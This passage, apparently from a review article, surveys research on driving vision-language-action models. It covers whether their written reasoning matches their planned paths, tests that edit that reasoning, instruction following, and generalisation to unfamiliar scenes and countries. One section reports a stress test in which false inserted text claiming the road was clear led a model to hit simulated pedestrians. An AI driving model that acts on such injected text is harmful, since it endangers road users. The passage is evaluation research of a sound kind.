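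These percentages are not rates for ordinary driving, because Yu and colleagues chose scenes to cover as many kinds of road and decision as possible, which probably overrepresents unusual manoeuvres. One annotator did most of the labelling. A second independently labelled only ten outputs, and agreed with the first on whether the reasoning was reliable in nine and on whether the path matched the reasoning and was safe in all ten. On 19 candidates for a separate set of dangerous cases, the two gave the same reliability label only 13 times, so the totals make the line between reliable and unreliable reasoning look sharper than it is.

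### Checking for mismatches while driving

If a mismatch is a warning sign, a car could check for it before following a plan. Yu and colleagues tried several such checks on the 100 reliable outputs.

A simple program turned the sentence and the path into labels such as "turn left" and compared them. It found nine of the 26 mismatches and raised 13 false alarms. Claude Opus 5.5, a general-purpose language model, found 18 mismatches with 15 false alarms when given the path's coordinates, and 21 with four false alarms when also given the car's position relative to its lane.

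The lane information helps because a path can bend with the road. In the bin example, the car moved from 0.96 m right of the lane's centre to 0.54 m left of it, which matches the leftward move described in the sentence. The path still ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the lane curved to the right.

The best version of this check flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths, along with 18 of the 91 safe ones. A simple alarm triggered by any road user within two seconds' travel flagged four of the unsafe paths and 33 of the safe ones. The two unsafe paths that the consistency check missed matched what their sentences described, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them.

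Using such a check in a car would be harder than these results suggest. People had already filtered out the unreliable reasoning, and a car would have to do this itself. The lane information came from a detailed map. Speed is also a problem, since one of the better language models took 3.75 seconds per check, while Alpamayo can replan every tenth of a second. A specialised decision model, Jev 1.14, took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching outputs.

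### Changing the reasoning

A path that matches the reasoning may still not depend on it. Manalu and colleagues tested for dependence by editing the text and keeping the images the same:

1. The model writes its reasoning and plans a path as usual.
2. The researchers change the reasoning, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left", and have the model plan again from the new text.
3. They measure the average distance between the two paths.
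4. They repeat this with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtract its effect. The result is

effect = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

5. They divide the effect by the distance the path moves when the cameras are blank.

The paraphrase serves as a control because a network may react to any change in wording. Suppose an edit that changes the meaning of the reasoning moves the path by 0.9 m, and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m. The change in meaning then accounts for 0.6 m. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 m, the change in meaning has 20% of that effect.

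The table gives each effect as a percentage of the camera effect, calculated from the distances that Manalu and colleagues report. Alpamayo 1.5 and R1 planned from recordings in NVIDIA's PAI-AV dataset, and ORION planned from nuScenes scenes. AutoVLA was tested on both, and the table shows its PAI-AV results.

| Edit | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten | 19 | 15 | 10 | −1 |
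| Decision negated | 18 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Decision from another scene | 14 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Text replaced by dots | 3 | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| Text deleted | 0 | 7 | 26 | 7 |

Removing the reasoning text from AutoVLA and ORION affects their driving more than most changes to its meaning do. In Alpamayo 1.5, by contrast, deleting the reasoning sentence moves the path no more than paraphrasing it does, but changing the decision it states clearly moves the path. A plausible explanation is that the images usually lead to the same path as the sentence, so the sentence matters mainly when it conflicts with them.

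Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, but the effect of removing the cameras is a very demanding standard for comparison. A car without cameras has almost nothing to steer by, and no sensible design would give a sentence as much influence as the entire view of the road. Rewriting the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 m more than paraphrasing it did, and by 2.1 m at the end of the path, which is enough to matter in traffic.

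A larger effect isn't necessarily better either. If researchers replace "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", a safe model should resist the change. The measure also records only how far the path moved, not whether it moved as the new text instructed.

In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues removed from the images the object that a model had given as the reason for its decision, such as a stopped truck, and let the model start again. In the examples they kept after quality checks, the new reasoning never treated the missing object as present. This is encouraging evidence that the models' reasons depend on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new decision. The paper gives examples of this failure but doesn't report how often it happened.

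### Stated direction and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked, without editing anything, whether cars went in the direction the models stated. Taken at face value, the results show that they did so less than half the time, in 71 of 155 cases (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for R1.

But this test classified a path as going left or right by the raw coordinates of its endpoint, without adjusting for the shape of the road. The path around the bin would therefore count as a contradiction, because it ended more than 6 m to the right.

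Even a slight bend can move a car further sideways than a small manoeuvre does. At 40 km/h, a car covers about 71 m in 6.4 seconds. On a curve with a radius of 1 km, which a driver would barely notice, following the lane moves the car about 2.5 m sideways. A nudge around a parked truck is often smaller than that. If many of the stated manoeuvres were nudges, and the bends went left and right about equally often, the test result would be near 50% even if the car carried out every stated manoeuvre.

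On the same dataset, AutoVLA went in the stated direction in 66 of 74 cases, so raw coordinates don't make the test useless for every model. But AutoVLA stated a direction in fewer scenes, and not the same ones. It also receives a driving instruction, which could push its text and its path in the same direction. If most of its stated directions were turns at junctions, the end of the path would be a good guide to whether it turned.

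In DriveAlignBench, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 15 of the 74 matching paths as mismatches when given only raw coordinates, a rough indication of the size of the problem. At that error rate, a typical result is still better than chance, but many of the 74 cases concerned speed or lane keeping, so the rate may be higher for moves to one side. Raw coordinates can also hide a mismatch when the car follows a bend in the stated direction without making the stated manoeuvre.

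The 46% figure is therefore poor evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts itself half the time. Recalculating the figure relative to the lane would show whether it does. Until then, the 26% from DriveAlignBench is a better estimate, because annotators considered the road and the video. However, that figure covers all kinds of manoeuvre and excludes unreliable reasoning.

### When observation and intervention disagree

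*VLADriveBench*, from researchers at Uber, compares ORION with Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in simple CARLA scenes. Each scene contains one thing to respond to, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car or a red light.

The researchers first looked at what the models wrote. With a pedestrian in the lane, ORION described things that weren't there in 50–72% of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17–21% for the Alpamayo models. Within 10 m of a red light, ORION got the colour right in only 54% of the cases where it mentioned the light. ORION's answers also contradicted each other in 14.3% of the outputs the researchers inspected by hand, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. Format may explain part of that gap, because ORION answers three questions per plan, while Alpamayo usually writes one sentence, which leaves less room for contradiction.

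They then compared stated and actual changes of speed, sorting both into accelerating, holding speed and slowing down, and counting any reasonable overlap as agreement. ORION's text and driving agreed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreed almost perfectly in some scenes, but only 13% of the time when a stopped car was 10 to 20 m ahead.

The cause of the low figure is fairly harmless. Alpamayo cautiously brakes early, so it is already moving very slowly at that distance while its text still contains an instruction to slow down.

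The researchers next replaced the reasoning with their own text, as the KAIST study did. As a check, they first used the same mechanism to feed each model its own reasoning. The path did not change at all, so the mechanism itself had no effect.

One test of ORION inserted text that had once accompanied braking throughout a drive on an empty road. This shortened the planned path at three seconds by an average of 0.44 m. But the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 m. A written instruction to accelerate made the car brake more. The text therefore affects ORION's driving, apparently regardless of what it means.

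Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. Text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened its planned path at two seconds by 0.35–0.39 m, and an instruction to speed up lengthened it by 0.08 m. The effects grew when the simulated car drove on. After 5.9 seconds of false text about a car ahead, the car had travelled 20 m less than without the text. On another empty road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four attempts after writing about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the road every time.

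Checking only whether the text and driving agree would therefore have ranked the two models in the wrong order for faithfulness. ORION's text and driving agree because both respond to the same images, while Alpamayo's often disagree even though the text influences the driving. The fog study of Alpamayo-R1 has the same problem. Yu and colleagues report that disturbing the images moved R1's path 5.3 times as far when its reasoning changed as when it didn't, but the disturbed images could have changed the reasoning and the path separately.

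A faithful model can also be easier to mislead. *VLADriveBench* put an obstacle in the simulated road and told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear. The model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the road in three out of four, but it still stopped for a car that blocked the lane. Without the false text, it stopped for every obstacle. The model could presumably make the same mistake if its own reasoning wrongly stated that the road was clear, and *DriveAlignBench* found that false claims about the scene are common.

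These effects may differ in size on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real images, so CARLA's unfamiliar graphics probably weaken its vision and increase the text's influence. There were also only four trials per obstacle. But the KAIST study used real images and found the same contrast, even though it drew different conclusions. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to changes in meaning, while ORION hardly did.

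*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* is harder to reconcile with this, since it found that when Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned a hazard in its reasoning, the mention had little effect on braking. The type of text could explain part of the difference, because an inserted order to brake is a much stronger signal than a passing mention of a hazard. The model may respond to the order but not to the mention.

### Training models to mean what they write

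Developers can reward a model for consistent reasoning, but it is unclear whether this makes the reasoning faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the driving. Training can improve the driving without making the reasoning more faithful.

The first test used 200 recorded scenes to compare Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether each reason fitted the scene. Steering improved most reliably when the reasoning had also improved, but the model's path often got closer to the human driver's even when the reasoning was unchanged or worse.

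Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner, which writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision before it plans a path. They check five links:

- from the camera images to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the decision
- from the decision to the path
- from the justification directly to the path

An output counts as consistent only if all five links hold. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, an unfaithful model could still pass every check.

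A small VLM critic called Pinocchio evaluates each link so that the checks can be used in training. The table shows results on about 20,000 German driving scenes, with the average distance from the human path in metres.

| Reward during reinforcement learning | Distance from human path | All five links hold (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 | 27.7 |
| Path accuracy only | 4.17 | 43.4 |
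| A VLM's comparison with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 |

Training for accuracy alone raised consistency by almost 16 points, so driving and reasoning are at least partly connected. Adding Pinocchio raised it by another 18 points but made the paths slightly less accurate. Even then, nearly two in five outputs failed at least one check.

Pinocchio learned from labels that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced, and Gemini also graded the final results, so part of Pinocchio's advantage may come from the planner learning Gemini's preferences. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87–95% of the links in a sample, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The planner trained with expert comparisons did better at describing the scene correctly (77% against 69%), while Pinocchio helped most with making the path match the text.

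Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The Pinocchio planner recognised the hazard, responded to it and connected the two in only 7.6% of its outputs, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to five successes instead of three. In one of the failures, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

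### Following instructions

The car's path should also match a passenger's instructions. Because the model doesn't write these instructions, a tester can give two different ones in the same scene and check whether the car follows each one.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds its benchmark from pairs of runs that start identically except for the instruction. The car might be told to turn left in one run and to go straight on in the other, with both manoeuvres possible. A car that always turns left follows half of the instructions but completes no pairs.

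The main test has 64 pairs in CARLA. Each instruction has three wordings, which makes 192 pairs, or 384 drives, per model. A second test has 30 pairs in reconstructions of real scenes. A program checks whether the car did what the passenger asked, such as parking inside the right space.

| Model | Single instructions, CARLA (%) | Pairs, CARLA (%) | Single instructions, real scenes (%) | Pairs, real scenes (%) |
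|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.2 | 0 | – | – |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 0 |
| SimLingo | 7.8 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | – | – | 13.3 | 0 |

Alpamayo 1.5 drove well in the real scenes, with no collisions or road departures and a progress score of 97 out of 100, but it didn't do what the passenger asked. This is a poor result for text-guided planning, which NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* lists among the model's highlights.

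You et al. emphasise that for 93.2% of successful runs in CARLA, the model failed the opposite instruction. They read this as a sign that models repeat a preferred behaviour. But success was so rare that chance would produce a similar figure. If a model follows 8% of instructions, and succeeds or fails on each independently, it will fail the opposite instruction 92% of the time. The low success rate is the stronger finding, especially since a controller with full information completed both instructions in every pair.

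Other results do point to fixed habits rather than responses to the instruction. LMDrive followed 14 instructions under all three wordings, which accounts for 42 of its 47 successes, but it never followed the opposite instruction. In a separate test on Waymo's recorded scenes, the instruction barely changed what four models planned. Their planned paths for the two instructions in a pair were 0.2–0.4 m apart, while the correct paths were on average 4 m apart.

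Wording also affected the results. SimLingo followed 15 of the 128 CARLA instructions under at least one wording but failed nine of those under another. No model completed both halves of a pair under all three wordings. No model succeeded in any of the 504 runs that involved visiting places in order, following a fallback plan or returning to a remembered place.

Some of the tasks may be too far from the models' training to fairly test whether they follow instructions. A model that can't park will fail "park in space B204" even if it interprets the instruction correctly. The models did succeed on a few pairs. Alpamayo 1.5 both passed and followed another vehicle when asked, and SimLingo kept to two different speed ranges on the same stretch of road.

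### Models that write no text

An end-to-end model that outputs only a path gives no explanation to compare with its driving. Its plans can still be inconsistent if they change from moment to moment without reason or differ between equivalent scenes.

A tester can measure stability by comparing two plans that the model makes a tenth of a second apart. The plans cover almost the same period, so their positions for the same moments should nearly coincide. NAVSIM's extended comfort check compares successive plans in this way, although it is only a small part of the total score. Yu and colleagues note that runtime monitors for robot arms also treat disagreement between consecutive plans as a sign of failure. A sudden change isn't always a fault, because a pedestrian may have just stepped into the road.

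Models that write text can also be inconsistent from one step to the next. *VLADriveBench* describes Alpamayo's reasoning switching between left and right turns in consecutive steps. In DriveAlignBench, requiring two mismatch alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but reduced the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. Many alarms evidently lasted for only one plan, because either the model's output or the monitor's judgement was unstable.

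Equal treatment is harder to define, since two scenes are rarely equivalent in every way that matters. A restyled NAVSIM scene is close to equivalent to its original when the new style has no bearing on the driving, as with a vintage photo. But the published results compare scores, and a model can get the same score for two different paths. Some models in *LaWanle* failed turns after a 4° rotation in one direction but not in the other. This may reflect unequal treatment, although the inside and outside of a turn don't leave the same room for error.

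A model should also change its plan when something relevant changes. The KAIST method of removing an object from the images can test this in any model with cameras, provided that the tester chooses the object instead of taking it from the model's text. The painted hazards can test it too, because Foutter and colleagues scored the paths' responses separately. The paths responded appropriately in 15–32% of cases, depending on the model.

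Some models reason in forms other than text. Tang and colleagues describe planners that first generate an image of the future scene, a map of occupied space or an internal simulation. A tester could replace that intermediate result and see whether the path changes, as the KAIST researchers did with sentences.

As in the tests with degraded images, a planner that ignores its cameras could score perfectly on both stability and equal treatment. To detect this, a test must include a change that should affect the driving, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

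## Tests in unfamiliar situations, cities and countries

A driving model can do well in a simulated test because it was trained on nearly the same situation. The CARLA simulator has a limited set of situations, objects and layouts, and researchers usually train and test on the same ones. Its construction sites, for example, always have the same warning sign and row of cones. A model that has only learned to change lanes when the sign appears could therefore score as well as one that has learned to drive around whatever blocks its lane, unless the test removes the sign.

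### Matched pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark that can distinguish such models. It has 100 pairs of CARLA routes, averaging 219 m in length. The two routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and destination, but one uses standard CARLA content and the other has a single change that the models have not trained on. For example, a pedestrian might cross the road on the familiar route and a crocodile on the unfamiliar one.

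The changes belong to 17 new classes of scenario, in four groups:

- **Things to ignore** (five classes), such as a construction site in the opposite lane or a photograph of a child on a bus stop
- **Things to steer around** (three classes), such as a car parked at an odd angle or an obstacle that CARLA doesn't normally include
- **Things to brake for** (five classes), such as an animal, a stop sign partly covered in snow, or a car that brakes without brake lights
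- **New behaviour** (four classes), such as waiting at a completely blocked road or staying behind people who are walking in the lane

Gerstenecker and colleagues report the generalisation gap as a share of the familiar score:

gap = (S(familiar) − S(unfamiliar)) / S(familiar)

SimLingo finished 79.3% of the familiar routes without an infraction and 55.0% of the unfamiliar ones. Its gap is (79.3 − 55.0) / 79.3, or 30.6%. The table gives success rates for all seven learned models in the study, averaged over three runs, and for a rule-based expert.

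| Model | Familiar (%) | Unfamiliar (%) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| ORION | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

The average gap for the learned models is 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. The expert's result shows that the unfamiliar routes can be solved. It doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise better than learned models, because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the expert's rules to cover the new scenarios.

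PlanT 2.0 has the largest gap, often doing the wrong thing even though the simulator gives it the true position of every object. Failing to recognise unfamiliar things in camera images therefore can't be the only problem.

The gap has the same weakness as relative robustness in the tests with degraded images, since a model that does badly everywhere can only have a small gap. ORION has the smallest gap but finishes fewer unfamiliar routes than four of the other models. Counting failures also gives a different impression, as SimLingo's failure rate more than doubled, from 20.7% to 45.0%, while TCP's rose only from 60.9% to 68.6%. Interpreting the gap therefore requires the success rates on both familiar and unfamiliar routes.

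SimLingo also went from slightly ahead of TransFuser++ on familiar routes to six points behind on unfamiliar ones. A different selection of 100 routes might reverse that order again, but SimLingo's 24-point drop is much harder to attribute to chance, because each unfamiliar route has a matching familiar one.

### What the models had learned instead

Gerstenecker and colleagues closely examined the four models that did best on familiar routes: HiP-AD, TransFuser++, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of the Driving Score and the Success Rate, is zero if a model finishes no route without an infraction.

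When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the car had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the obstacle to disappear. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++, which uses lidar as well as cameras, had the smallest drop (26.7%) but still didn't stop reliably. In one case it correctly detected the vehicle in front but planned a path into it at full speed.

When a wall blocked the road, all four models' combined scores fell from around 100 to zero. On four of the five wall routes, the wall carried a life-size photograph of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. The photograph doesn't explain why TransFuser++ failed, because its lidar measures distance. It also doesn't explain the failures on the fifth route, which presumably used the plain brick wall that comes with the benchmark.

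The construction sites gave the clearest evidence of memorised cues. TransFuser++ scored 33 at standard sites and zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at standard sites and zero without the cones, although the large warning sign was still there and the planner was given its position. Both models seem to have learned to recognise a CARLA construction site rather than to avoid obstacles in their lane. With completely new obstacles, none of the four models scored above 23.

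SimLingo hit people walking along the lane ahead in 87% of cases. It slowed down, but its text often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. It had apparently learned to follow and describe vehicles, and it responded to pedestrians as if they were vehicles too.

The models did much better when they only had to brake for something that looked unfamiliar, with an average drop of 7.2%. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to react properly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles. SimLingo's infractions at altered stop signs rose from 6% to 33%, though it still recognised the signs and stopped, only too far from the line for CARLA's rules.

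Ignoring irrelevant objects was easiest, although PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way.

### How well matched are the pairs?

The largest average drop, 53.6%, was in the group that tests new behaviour. This figure probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the unfamiliar routes are also harder. In three of the group's four classes, the familiar route is an open road, while the unfamiliar one is blocked and the car has to wait. In the fourth, both routes have a construction site, but on the unfamiliar one a pedestrian crosses while the car is passing it.

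The pairs that require steering or braking are better matched, because the car usually has to perform the same manoeuvre on both routes. The average drops on these pairs, 33.6% and 7.2%, are therefore cleaner estimates of the generalisation gap, although driving into a wall is a serious failure regardless of the comparison.

The classes are also small, with about six pairs each on average, so results for a whole group are more reliable than those for a single class, such as walls or mailboxes. UniAD's score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% on the unfamiliar routes, from about 7 to 13, which is more likely to be noise around a very low score than a real improvement.

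Fail2Drive will probably get easier with time because its routes and objects are public. Its rules forbid training on the new scenarios, but the benchmark relies on developers to comply. AlpaSim's private test scenes offer better protection against such training.

InterPlan, an older test of rare situations, turns recorded nuPlan scenes into 80 difficult ones, with construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers. PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, scores 92 out of 100 on a standard nuPlan test and 42 on InterPlan. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the driving-software company Applied Intuition, reports 94 and 71 for its own planner. That planner's training included computer-generated construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalkers, and Wu and colleagues say that InterPlan's scenes resemble its training scenes. Training on such hazards is sensible, but it means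 that InterPlan no longer tests how this planner handles unfamiliar situations.

### What changes in another country

Moving a car to another country can change six things at once:

- the side of the road that traffic uses
- the signs and road markings (Japan's stop sign is a triangle pointing down, for example)
- the rules on right of way, turning at red lights, bus lanes and so on
- the layout of roads and junctions
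- the habits of other drivers and pedestrians
- the vehicle and its cameras, if the developer uses a different model there

If all six change together, a lower score shows that the model has a problem but not what the problem is. Each existing test covers some of these changes, and most leave out the cameras, the driving or both.

### Applying the wrong country's rules

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests vision-language models on local traffic rules, using 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, India, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US. The questions never name the country, so the model has to infer it from signs, number plates and vehicles.

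Ma and colleagues first wrote a handbook of rules for 13 kinds of situation that countries treat differently. They used an object detector and a large VLM to find matching scenes in six public datasets, then generated questions whose wrong options would be right in another country. To remove questions that didn't depend on local rules, they kept each scene the same and substituted the other countries' rules. This and other filtering cut about 17,000 questions to 5,800. Ma and colleagues call these questions "human-validated", but experts reviewed only a tenth of them. A language model that agreed with the experts 91% of the time checked the full set.

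The seven existing models, all open and with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 42–61% of the questions correctly. Accuracy differed greatly between some countries. The table shows accuracy on perception questions, which ask about things such as signs and signals. The last column shows accuracy when the question included the relevant local rule.

| Accuracy on perception (%) | US | Japan | Japan, with the rule |
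|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 64.5 | 2.0 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 81.7 | 22.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.0 | 16.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4 | 15.6 | 94.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 71.1 | 46.9 | 91.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 91.9 | 31.9 | 94.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.4 | 17.6 | 95.8 |

A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so LLaVA must have consistently chosen particular wrong answers, like a driver confidently applying another country's rules.

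Ma and colleagues conclude that the models correctly identify what is in the scene but lack knowledge of the rule. They sorted a sample of errors by hand and, for InternVL3-8B, attributed 84% of the errors for Japan and 77% of those for India to missing knowledge of local rules. In one example, the model identified the UK, India and China from clues in the images but described the school-warning sign in each as a yellow diamond.

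The large improvement from supplying the rule may support this conclusion less than it seems to, because the text of the rule could give away the answer. Three models scored 65–66% when Ma and colleagues gave them the rule without the image, and 59–61% with the image but no rule. So part of the improvement comes from text that makes the image less necessary.

The Japanese results are much less alarming for planning questions, which ask what the car should do. The seven models scored 67–89% on these in Japan, and five of them did better there than in the US. Road signs dominate the Japanese questions, so the very low perception scores may largely reflect a few unfamiliar signs. But Ma and colleagues point out that models can often answer planning questions correctly by choosing to slow down or yield, so the planning scores could overstate their ability.

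Each country's scenes come from a different dataset, with its own cameras and mix of questions, so a difference between Japan and the US is also a difference between two datasets. Differences in traffic rules are also hard to separate from which side of the road people drive on. Ma and colleagues give the example of turning right on red, which is generally banned in Japan, Singapore and the UK but often allowed in China and the US. Traffic drives on the left in the first three countries, so a right turn there crosses the oncoming lane, unlike in China and the US.

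Hiding the country makes the test harder than real driving in one respect, since a car can locate itself by satellite and its developer could then supply the local rules. The results suggest that this would help if the system picked the right rule for each scene. Giving the models the full handbook for all the countries did not reliably work better than giving them the one relevant rule. The models tended to rely on whatever rule they received, and accuracy dropped noticeably when that rule didn't match the scene.

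Asking the models to reason before answering made five of the seven worse. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall accuracy fell from 58.8% to 50.5%. When a model lacked the right rule, a longer explanation apparently gave it more chances to settle on the wrong one.

Ma and colleagues got a larger improvement by training two of the models to give, without the handbook, the answers they had given with it. InternVL3-8B's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 77.3%, about the same as when it was given the rule. The training covered the same six countries as the test, so this is evidence that models can learn local rules, but it doesn't show whether they can cope with a country they weren't trained on.

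### People and models in Lima and New York

*Robusto-2* (Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues, 2026) compared ten drivers from Lima, ten drivers from New York and ten VLMs. All 30 answered the same 20 questions about each of 20 five-second video clips, ten from each city. The researchers used the same camera in both cities, which avoids one of the problems with GeoDrive-Bench.

The questions covered facts about the scene, ratings from 1 to 10 (such as how dangerous the situation was), hypothetical crashes, and reasoning about things like right of way. Drivers from the two cities gave similar answers, but their answers often differed from the VLMs'. Whether a clip came from Lima or New York made little overall difference to the answers of drivers or VLMs.

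This is weak evidence that VLMs cope equally well in both cities. Cespedes and colleagues started with 200 clips and chose the ones from each city on which several VLMs disagreed most. This would tend to make the two sets similarly difficult and hide any difference between the cities. Choosing clips by how much the models disagreed could also exaggerate the difference between people and models.

The distributions of the VLMs' ratings for Lima and New York differed significantly for 31 of the 50 combinations of model and rating question. The largest difference was in ratings of how well an autonomous vehicle would handle the scene. But the clips show different events, so the events rather than the city may have caused these differences.

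The researchers used a small language model from the Qwen family to compare written answers, scoring each pair from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The average score between people and VLMs was 0.22. It fell to zero without the two VLMs related to the scoring model, which seems to have been biased towards their answers.

A more basic limit for safety purposes is that many of the questions have no correct answer, so a model that disagrees with a person isn't necessarily wrong. It would be useful to know if a model missed a hazard in Lima that local drivers noticed, but measuring how similar their answers are can't show that.

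### Planners in a new city

Several studies test how well planners drive in a new city, but these planners receive maps and lists of objects instead of camera images. These tests can show the effects of road layout and of which side of the road traffic drives on, without the effects of unfamiliar scenery.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a planner to imitate human drivers in 3,200 short scenes from Boston. They tested it in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and it reached its goal in 42% of nine-second scenes. A planner trained in Singapore failed in 63% of the Boston scenes. In one of these, it kept to the left, drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on.

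Most of these failures don't result from the change of city. A planner trained on the same number of scenes from Singapore succeeded in only 55% of the Singapore tests, 13 points more than the planner trained on Boston scenes. Its failures there are probably due to the small amount of training data. In more than half of the Singapore planner's failures in Boston, the car simply ran out of time.

Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston planner further on Singapore's map. Their method, NOMAD, fills the map with simulated cars that all use the same planner. It rewards them for reaching their goals and penalises collisions and leaving the road, while keeping their behaviour close to what the planner learned from human drivers. The method needs no recordings of Singapore drivers. Success rose to 87–94%, depending on which version of the planner they chose. When they adapted a Singapore planner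 to Boston, failures fell from 63.3% to 13.6%.

After this practice, the new city is no longer unfamiliar, so the 87–94% measures how well the planner adapts, and the 42% measures how well it generalises. The same kind of practice on Boston's map instead also improved the planner's performance in Singapore, but its success rate levelled off much lower.

In the main tests, the planner also controlled every other moving vehicle, so it didn't have to deal with local habits, such as drivers who force their way in. Wang and colleagues list local driving culture among the things that a map can't fully capture.

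### Leaving one city out

In *To Route or to Adapt?*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) gave a planner extra training on three of the four cities in nuPlan (Boston, Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore) and tested it on the fourth. They repeated this so that each city served once as the test city.

After the extra training, the planner's average sideways offset in open-loop tests for Singapore improved by 35%, from 8.64 m to 5.60 m. But in a closed-loop simulator, its score fell from 0.858 to 0.598, and its score for staying on the road fell from 0.97 to 0.76. The closed-loop score fell in all four cities, significantly in three.

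The offset is a poor measure of driving. It is the planned path's greatest sideways distance from the direction of the car's starting lane, so a correct turn increases it, and a car that barely moves has almost none. Li and colleagues found that two other ways of adapting the planner got low offsets by producing useless paths. With one, the car covered only 12 m in eight seconds. The extra training made the driving worse in the new city, even though it reduced the offset by 35%.

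The same study shows that a planner's accuracy can vary widely between unfamiliar sites within one country. Li and colleagues trained versions of their planner for four sites, including two university campuses in Japan, and tested them at three new sites in one Japanese prefecture. The best version had average offsets of 4.5 m and 4.8 m at two of the new sites but 31.9 m at the third, an open park without the paired lanes that all the training sites had.

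They also asked whether a car could handle a new place by choosing the most suitable of the four versions for each scene, but even a perfect choice would have reduced the average offset by only 0.9 m. In a separate comparison, further training that included 20 scenes from one of the new sites reduced the average offset from 12.4 m to 6.9 m. The researchers tested this training only in open loop, and the Singapore result gives reason to doubt that the driving improved as much as the offset did.

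### TerraZero's drive on the left

Wu and colleagues report a much better result for unfamiliar cities. They trained five planners on different collections of maps and tested each planner on the Waymo dataset and each of the four nuPlan cities. A planner trained only on nuPlan's US cities scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left instead of right. A planner whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. Realism measures how closely simulated driving matches recorded driving.

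The choice of training maps also made little difference elsewhere. A planner trained on only five artificial CARLA towns averaged 0.720 for realism across the targets, compared with 0.731 for the best planner. Each result is based on about 100 scenes, so these differences are too small to rank the planners.

The safety results make it less likely that the realism measure simply misses bad driving. The safety score is the lowest result from four checks, including driving direction, so a car that kept to the right in Singapore would have scored badly. The five planners averaged 0.833 in Singapore, among the highest averages for any target. In the safety test, though, all other traffic repeated its recorded movements.

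At first sight, this contradicts the NOMAD study, in which a planner trained on one side of the road drove on the wrong side in the other country. Both studies used nuPlan cities, and neither used cameras. Three differences in training could explain the results:

- NOMAD's starting planner copied human drivers from a single city. If everyone in the training data keeps left, keeping left is as good a rule as following the lane. TerraZero's planners never copied human drivers and learned only by trial and error.
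- TerraZero rewards a car for aligning with its lane and penalises driving against the traffic. NOMAD's reward covers only goals, collisions and leaving the road.
- TerraZero varies the vehicles, the rewards and the traffic in each training run, so a fixed habit is less likely to work every time.

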